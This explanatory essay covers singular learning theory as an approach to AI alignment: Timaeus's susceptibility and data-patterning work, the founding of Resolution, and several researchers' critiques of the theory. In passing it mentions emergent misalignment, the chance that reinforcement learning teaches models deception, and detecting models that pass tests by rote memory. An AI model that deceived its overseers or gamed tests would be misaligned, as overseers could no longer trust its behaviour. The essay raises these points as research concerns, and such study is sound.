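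The theory predicts that if two tasks use separate weights, the covariance between their losses will be zero. Adam and colleagues tested this on a two-layer transformer that had learned both addition and division modulo 97. They gave each task its own symbols to encourage separate mechanisms. Across 10,000 problems, the covariances between tasks clustered tightly around zero, while those within a task were much larger. When one problem was drawn at random from each task, a single score computed from the sampled losses ranked the same task's problem higher 93% of the time. The covariances also set apart the trivial divisions with a numerator of zero. These results fit the prediction, although nobody has examined the network's internals to confirm that the mechanisms are separate.

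They then mapped 10,000 photographs according to how the image classifier Inception-v1 treats them. Animals separated from objects, with fruit and vegetables in between, and dogs, primates and birds formed their own regions. The layout broadly matched WordNet, a hand-built hierarchy of English words. The map had no coherent structure at the start of training. The split between animals and objects appeared early, followed by a cluster of dogs and then finer groups.

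The results on photographs show that the method works on a real network, but they reveal little new, since any good measure of similarity should group dogs together. Computing the kernel took three hours on four high-end processors. Adam and colleagues stress that the method shows correlation, not causation, so they present it as a way to find hypotheses that other methods can test.

### Working backwards from structure to data

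Suppose a developer adds a small amount of code to a model's training data. Any measurable property of the network, such as the complexity of one attention head, may shift slightly. Hoogland calls the rate of this shift, relative to the amount of data added, a susceptibility. Kreer and colleagues' influence function is the special case in which the added data is one training example and the property is the loss on another.

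Researchers can compute susceptibilities for many pieces of data and many heads, arrange them in a matrix, and look for the main patterns. In Hoogland's example, one pattern separated the heads in the induction circuit from the others, and the tokens most closely tied to that pattern were ones that induction can predict. This is interpretability because researchers start with the data and a trained network and find out what the data shaped.

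*Patterning* (2026) works backward from a given form of generalization to the training data that would lead to it. If one percent more code raises some measure of an induction head by 0.5, and the developer wants it to rise by 1, then two percent more code is a sensible first try. With many structures to steer and many kinds of data to adjust, the same reasoning gives a system of equations to solve. A developer could adjust the data once before training or keep correcting it during training. The paper reports several experiments in which data changes chosen using susceptibilities predictably altered the structures that formed.

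This is the closest Timaeus has come to writing structure into a network rather than reading it. But a susceptibility describes the effect of a small change, while the safety worry is about inputs very unlike the training data. Hoogland proposes adding higher-order corrections, as physicists do, and hopes the first few will be enough. Whether they will is still an open empirical question.

### Large models and real alignment work

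In early 2025, Timaeus announced that it had scaled its main techniques to models with billions of parameters. A few hundred samples often gave consistent measurements even for large models, which was a welcome surprise because more parameters might have required far more samples. Consistent measurements can still be wrong, though, and plain SGLD consistently gives underestimates at very degenerate points. Timaeus said its results did not yet establish that the techniques would work on frontier models with hundreds of billions of parameters, or that they would make AI safer.

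Timaeus aimed to demonstrate concrete safety improvements on current frontier models within six to twelve months. It was working on two projects with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). One was on whether SLT can be used to detect when a model passes a test by rote memory, and the other was on how far anyone could compress a model's weights, which matters if a thief tries to smuggle them out.

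There is no public sign that any of this has changed how a developer aligns a model. In mid-2026 Resolution, whose founders include Timaeus's leaders, wrote that no nonprofit working on alignment theory had yet affected how deep learning works at the frontier. That is well short of the 2025 goal. MATS's *Dan Murfet, Jesse Hoogland* page offers trainee researchers a project that would be a more modest test. The task is to predict what fraction of the training data must be harmful code to cause emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to misbehave more widely. Success would link a measurable change in data to a failure that alignment researchers already care about.

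#### The risk of speeding up AI

Tools that help people choose data could also help them build more powerful models. *Announcing Timaeus* acknowledged in 2023 that progress in SLT or developmental interpretability might accelerate AI capabilities in the medium term. Timaeus said it took this risk seriously, was seeking advice from other alignment researchers, and would soon have institutional arrangements to handle it. Its plan to draw more scientists into alignment carried a similar risk, but Timaeus argued that scientists were becoming interested anyway, and that the open questions were when they would start to contribute and what they would work on.

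The later focus on data makes it harder to dismiss the risk that the theory will also advance capabilities. Hoogland argues that alignment and capability training differ mainly in their data. If he is right, a theory of which data produces which mechanisms will help with both. Resolution's policy is to review work for possible misuse and then, by default, publish it openly and quickly.

#### From Timaeus to Resolution

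Daniel Murfet, the mathematician who first proposed using SLT for alignment, gave up a tenured post at the University of Melbourne in early 2025 to direct research at Timaeus. In June 2026 he, Hoogland and Stan van Wingerden helped found a larger nonprofit with Geoffrey Irving, then chief scientist at the UK's AISI, and other members of its alignment team. They named it Sequent, then found two weeks later that a startup already had the name and changed it to Resolution, as Irving explained in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*.

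Timaeus started in 2023 with about $145,000. In July 2026, Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* reported that the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving considered its grant to Resolution its biggest yet for technical AI safety. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is firm and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs.

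Furman is not among Resolution's named founders, and the March 2026 version of the influence-function paper still lists him at the University of Melbourne.

SLT is now one of several approaches at Resolution, whose founders don't expect it to be enough. They write that it might provide "the knobs" (when to intervene in training to influence a model most) but not the settings (how the model ought to behave). For the settings, they look to scalable oversight, a family of methods in which AI systems help people judge work too difficult for them to judge alone.

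## Doubts that Furman and others raise

Watanabe's theorems describe a Bayesian learner, but developers train networks with SGD or similar methods. Furman regards this as a real gap. In the discussion below his January 2026 essay, *Deep learning as program synthesis*, he described two tasks that a Bayesian learner would master from few examples but that SGD would struggle with or fail at.

### SGD is not a Bayesian learner

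A pseudorandom function is a short program whose outputs look random to anyone who lacks its secret key. An engineer could write one into the weights of a large enough network, so it has some prior probability. If the key has 128 bits and each example reveals one bit of output, each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong keys. A Bayesian learner would find the right key within 150 examples, but it would have to weigh 2¹²⁸ keys. SGD can't learn the function in a feasible number of steps, because if it could, anyone could tell the outputs from random ones by training a network on them, which would break the cryptography built on such functions.

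Parities are a milder case. The learner is given strings of n bits and must predict whether an odd number of k particular bits are 1, without knowing which bits count. With n = 100 and k = 5, there are about 75 million possible sets of bits, and 35 random examples are almost always enough to identify the right one. One reader of the essay noted that the computation a simple network needs to learn this by gradient descent grows roughly as nᵏ, which here is ten billion. A guess that uses four of the five right bits does no better than chance, so the slope of the loss gives very little guidance.

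Furman also pointed out that what SGD learns early shapes what it learns later. The Bayesian posterior multiplies one factor per example, so the order of the examples makes no difference. The same reader recalled an experiment in which a network had to combine the answers to several simple image problems into a single parity. When trained only on the final answer, the network failed to learn once there were around four images. When also trained on the answers to the separate problems, it could handle 20. This dependence on order matters for the hope that SLT will show developers when to intervene in training, because an exact Bayesian learner ends up in the same place regardless of when the data arrives. If timing matters, it must be because SGD differs from such a learner.

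Furman still thinks there is a good chance that a Bayesian account is "like 80% of the story". He tentatively believes that the average loss, rather than the noise from small batches, explains why training succeeds and which solutions it favours, though he admits this is somewhat controversial. Part of his case is that networks learn reasonably well under many different optimizers and settings, which have the loss in common. But even if he is right, SGD may not behave like a Bayesian learner, because it responds to slopes and not to volume.

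Murfet once set the difference aside in a debate with a sceptic, because the crux of their disagreement was whether a basic understanding of learning would prove useful. Murfet wasn't claiming that the difference doesn't matter, and has elsewhere called it one of the open questions about SLT.

Some evidence suggests that the gap between gradient descent and Bayesian sampling is modest. Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, criticizes the theory on other grounds but rejects this objection because the two methods give similar results in experiments. *Is SGD a Bayesian Sampler?* (2021), which Skalse co-wrote, compared how often SGD finds a given function with that function's Bayesian probability. The two were strongly correlated, with smaller differences that depended on the training settings.

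The best theoretical reply is Hennick and De Baerdemacker's *Almost Bayesian* (2026). They model the late stage of SGD as diffusion through a porous material, where some places are harder to reach than others. They find that if plain SGD with reasonable settings settles into a local distribution, that distribution is effectively a tempered Bayesian posterior, adjusted for how accessible each place is. (Tempering changes how strongly the data counts, as β does in the LLC estimator.) This supports using the LLC to study a network near the end of training. But parities and pseudorandom functions raise the separate problem of whether SGD reaches the right neighbourhood in the first place.

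### Nobody has defined a program in parameter space

Furman's argument relies on networks having effective programs, but he says that no formal account of them exists. Different programs can compute the same function, so a definition has to refer to the parameters. An obvious idea is to divide parameter space into regions, one for each program.

Furman explains why this fails. A smooth path can lead from a parameter setting that implements program A to one that implements program B, where A has a subroutine that B lacks. The network's behaviour changes smoothly along the path, so there is no natural point at which to say that the subroutine disappeared.

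Furman looks for an answer in degeneracies. Suppose a network computes g(x) + a·h(x), where h is the subroutine and a is a single weight. As a falls from 1 to 0, the output changes continuously. But at exactly a = 0, the parameters inside h stop affecting the output and can take any value, just as the weights into a dead neuron can. The number of free directions in parameter space therefore changes suddenly even though the network's behaviour doesn't, and algebraic geometry studies such changes. Furman credits these ideas mainly to Murfet and his students.

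This clue is promising but hard to apply in practice, because ordinary training seldom brings a weight to exactly zero. At a = 0.000001 the subroutine is still formally present, though its effect may be too small to notice. A usable definition would have to allow for weights that are only close to zero.

Furman also wants to know how SGD moves from one program to another. With squared error, the loss would keep falling if a network's outputs could move in a straight line towards the right answers, but the parameters allow the outputs to take only some routes. Furman suggests that programs that share parts may lie close together, with simple ones on the way to complex ones, so that training builds a program piece by piece instead of searching through all possible programs. He calls this idea speculative and imprecise.

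A related worry is that researchers rarely find clean programs inside networks. Furman answers with a thought experiment adapted from a neuroscience paper. Neuroscientists who studied an Atari-era microprocessor by probing and disabling single transistors would get messy results, because one transistor helps to keep the score, draw the characters and play the sound. Yet the chip runs programs. This is a fair reply to the claim that messy results refute the hypothesis, but until someone defines a program, it is hard to say which results would refute it.

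### Reinforcement learning

Furman says he is "strongly ready to defend" his hypothesis for supervised and self-supervised learning, with standard networks and tasks such as classifying images or predicting text. He believes it also holds for reinforcement learning, but he has thought less about that and is less confident. This limit matters for a safety argument because developers rely on reinforcement learning for frontier models, and a model rewarded for its actions may have more opportunity to learn deception than one that only predicts text.

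The mathematics also fits reinforcement learning less neatly. SLT normally assumes that the examples are independent draws from one fixed source. In reinforcement learning, the model's own actions help produce its data, so the source shifts as the model learns. Skalse notes that the assumption can be relaxed in some ways, so this obstacle doesn't prove that the theory can't apply.

### Finite data and inexact singularities

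Dmitry Vaintrob, who has run experiments with the LLC, accepts Watanabe's theorems but doubts that they describe real networks. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, he compares SLT to the harmonic oscillator, the physicist's model of a weight on a spring. Many systems behave like one in some limit, but that limit doesn't always apply.

One of his objections is that the theorems hold the network fixed while the number of examples n grows without bound. Real networks have many parameters, and in the worst case the amount of data needed to guarantee the prediction grows exponentially with some power of that number. The free energy formula, nL + λ log n, leaves out terms that may become negligible only when n is very large. Suppose two solutions fit equally well and one has a λ lower by 10. With 100,000 examples, the lower λ reduces that solution's free energy by about 115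 relative to the other's. If the omitted terms favour the other solution by a constant 200, the solution with the lower λ doesn't have the lower free energy until n reaches about 485 million.

Vaintrob's other objection is that a singularity has to be exact. The loss w⁴ has λ = 1/4, but adding a tiny quadratic term to get w⁴ + 0.000001w² changes the true λ to 1/2, the value for any regular model with one parameter. The added term only matters at losses below about 10⁻¹², so a learner would need something like a trillion examples to detect it. With less data than that, the landscape acts as if λ were still 1/4, so the theorem is correct in the limit but misleading for the amount of data anyone has.

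The same example suggests a partial defence, since a measurement at realistic scales would give the useful value. *Initial Quick Thoughts on Singular Learning Theory* (2025) makes a similar point about SGD. Once the differences in loss within a region are smaller than the batch noise, SGD can't make further progress on average, so the region is effectively singular for SGD. But these "pseudo-singularities" depend on the learning rate and batch size, not only on the model and data.

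#### Grokking and circuits since 2023

In 2023 Furman wrote that SLT didn't have all the answers, and that nobody had rigorously shown how it fits with grokking and circuits. Measurement has advanced since then. Vaintrob and Nina Panickssery found that LLC estimates track the description length of what a network learns in modular addition, both when it memorizes and when it generalizes. Wang and colleagues used refined LLCs to help find a circuit for nested brackets.

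The explanation has made less progress. Vaintrob points to an analysis of modular addition that uses mean field theory, a method from physics that replaces many interacting parts with their average effect. It predicts that each neuron's weights behave like a random draw from a fixed distribution, and that the network gets the right answers because the errors of many neurons average out. Experiments with a noisy form of SGD confirmed the predictions. To a first approximation, the free energy depends on an integral over that distribution rather than on a basin around any singularity, and the resulting number is not a fraction, which λ always is.

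His other example is approximating a large weight matrix by the product of two thinner ones. A matrix's singular values measure how strongly it stretches its main directions. SLT makes a useful prediction here only if some of these values are exactly zero and the rest are clearly above zero. In real models they decrease gradually. If the i-th value is i^(−0.4), which is within the range Vaintrob gives, the hundredth is 0.16 and the thousandth is 0.06, and no gap separates values that could be treated as zero from the others. He reports that the SLT approximation is then wrong even about how the free energy grows with n. Aoyagi's formula, which Furman and Lau used to test their estimator, also depends on a matrix's exact rank, so those tests don't address this objection.

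Vaintrob admires Timaeus's experiments and thinks they are valuable whether or not singularities explain them. Quantities such as the LLC estimate and susceptibilities come from statistical physics and make sense without the singular limit. This helps the case for Timaeus's tools more than it helps Furman's own case, because he wants exact degeneracies to help define programs.

In a 2026 debate in the comments on *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, a researcher who works on SLT objected to calling it a theory of infinite data. Most of its mathematics deals with the difference between the loss on a finite sample and the average loss, and physicists often use similar approximations successfully. The researcher thought only experiments could show where the approximation holds. An opponent replied that theory could settle some cases, and guessed that networks usually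 start to generalize before the terms SLT keeps become larger than the ones it drops. The disagreement depends mainly on that guess, which can be tested, at least in small networks. Murfet had said in 2023 that the free energy formula worked surprisingly well with fairly little data in early experiments, but that its value for large language models was an open question.

The 2026 post's author used to suggest SLT to newcomers who liked mathematics, but now suggests mean field theory and Tensor Programs, a related body of work on very wide networks. That work produced a way to choose training settings on a small network and reuse them on a larger one, perhaps the clearest practical success of deep learning theory. The author concedes that this success does little for safety.

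### Does a low λ mean a simple solution?

Skalse argues that SLT can't explain why neural networks generalize well, because nothing in the theory guarantees that solutions with a low λ are simple. *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* illustrates this with a model that has 15 parameters and fits polynomials:

f(x) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃x + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅x⁴.

Five parameters multiply together to give the coefficient of x⁴, so they can change in many ways without affecting it. Skalse concludes that x⁴ has a lower λ than a simpler polynomial through the same data point, and that the model would therefore be biased toward the more complex polynomial.

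The example doesn't work as intended. If the inputs take at least five different values, each coefficient contributes 1/2 to λ whether or not it is zero, so every polynomial has λ = 5/2. The multiplicity m breaks the tie, and a higher m means more volume. At their most degenerate settings, the constant f(x) = 1 has m = 11 and x⁴ has m = 7, so the model is slightly biased towards the simpler function. But Skalse's general point still holds, as Lau and colleagues' odd model with the lookup table shows.

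Skalse adds that SLT ignores the parameter-function map, which assigns a function to each parameter setting. Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, replied that λ depends directly on this map, as well as on the data and the prior. Both have a point, since calculating λ for a particular network requires its map, but Watanabe's general theorems don't show which functions that map will favour.

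In the comments on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Murfet replied that SLT comes close to explaining how a model with too many parameters can generalize well at all. Murfet said it doesn't explain why neural networks in particular do so on natural data, though it reduces much of that question to why their λ is low. Skalse agreed with this description of the dispute. Murfet also accepted that some introductions to SLT had led readers to think it explained more than it did, and said its value at that time lay in understanding phase transitions and emergent structure.

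Furman needs an answer to the harder question, and in his 2026 essay he looks for it in the parameter-function map, as Skalse does. Skalse's explanation is that this map gives simple functions exponentially more parameter settings than complex ones. Another commenter pointed out that the mathematical argument for this gives only an upper bound and applies to any simple map, including ones that generalize badly. So Skalse's alternative also doesn't explain what is special about neural networks.

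One reader sketched how SLT might help by linking low λ to simplicity in neural networks. If a network with three neurons could have generated the data, a network with four has one to spare, which creates extra degeneracies and lowers λ. This link depends on small networks being a good model of how the world produces data.

A reviewer of Timaeus's 2023 agenda called it one of the most interesting in alignment but doubted that phase transitions should be the main object of study. The reviewer also wanted to know what distinguishes neural networks from other singular models, and asked for a version of SLT that covers SGD or some other learner that computers can actually run. Timaeus has since moved its focus from phase transitions to data, and *Almost Bayesian* begins to address the request about SGD.

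### Is structural understanding necessary, or even possible?

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues consider the opposing view that developers can align models without understanding their internal structure. Their argument about the limits of testing shows that some risk remains after testing, but not that SLT will reduce it more efficiently than better tests, monitoring or restrictions on what a model can do.

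The other view is that the structure of large networks is too complicated to understand. The comparison with thermodynamics helps here, because engineers learned to build safer engines without tracking individual molecules. A few well-chosen measurements might likewise be enough for a network. It is much less clear whether they would reveal a rare but dangerous mechanism, since an average can hide it.

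The sceptic who debated Murfet accepted that Timaeus's early experiments supported SLT, but thought they didn't show it was useful, because ordinary experiments could have answered the same questions. Murfet conceded that SLT had not yet been proven useful. He asked whether the sceptic would be persuaded if experiments confirmed nontrivial claims from SLT about what fine-tuning does to models. The sceptic said that interesting predictions of that kind, or a notable improvement in predicting how models behave, would change their view a lot.
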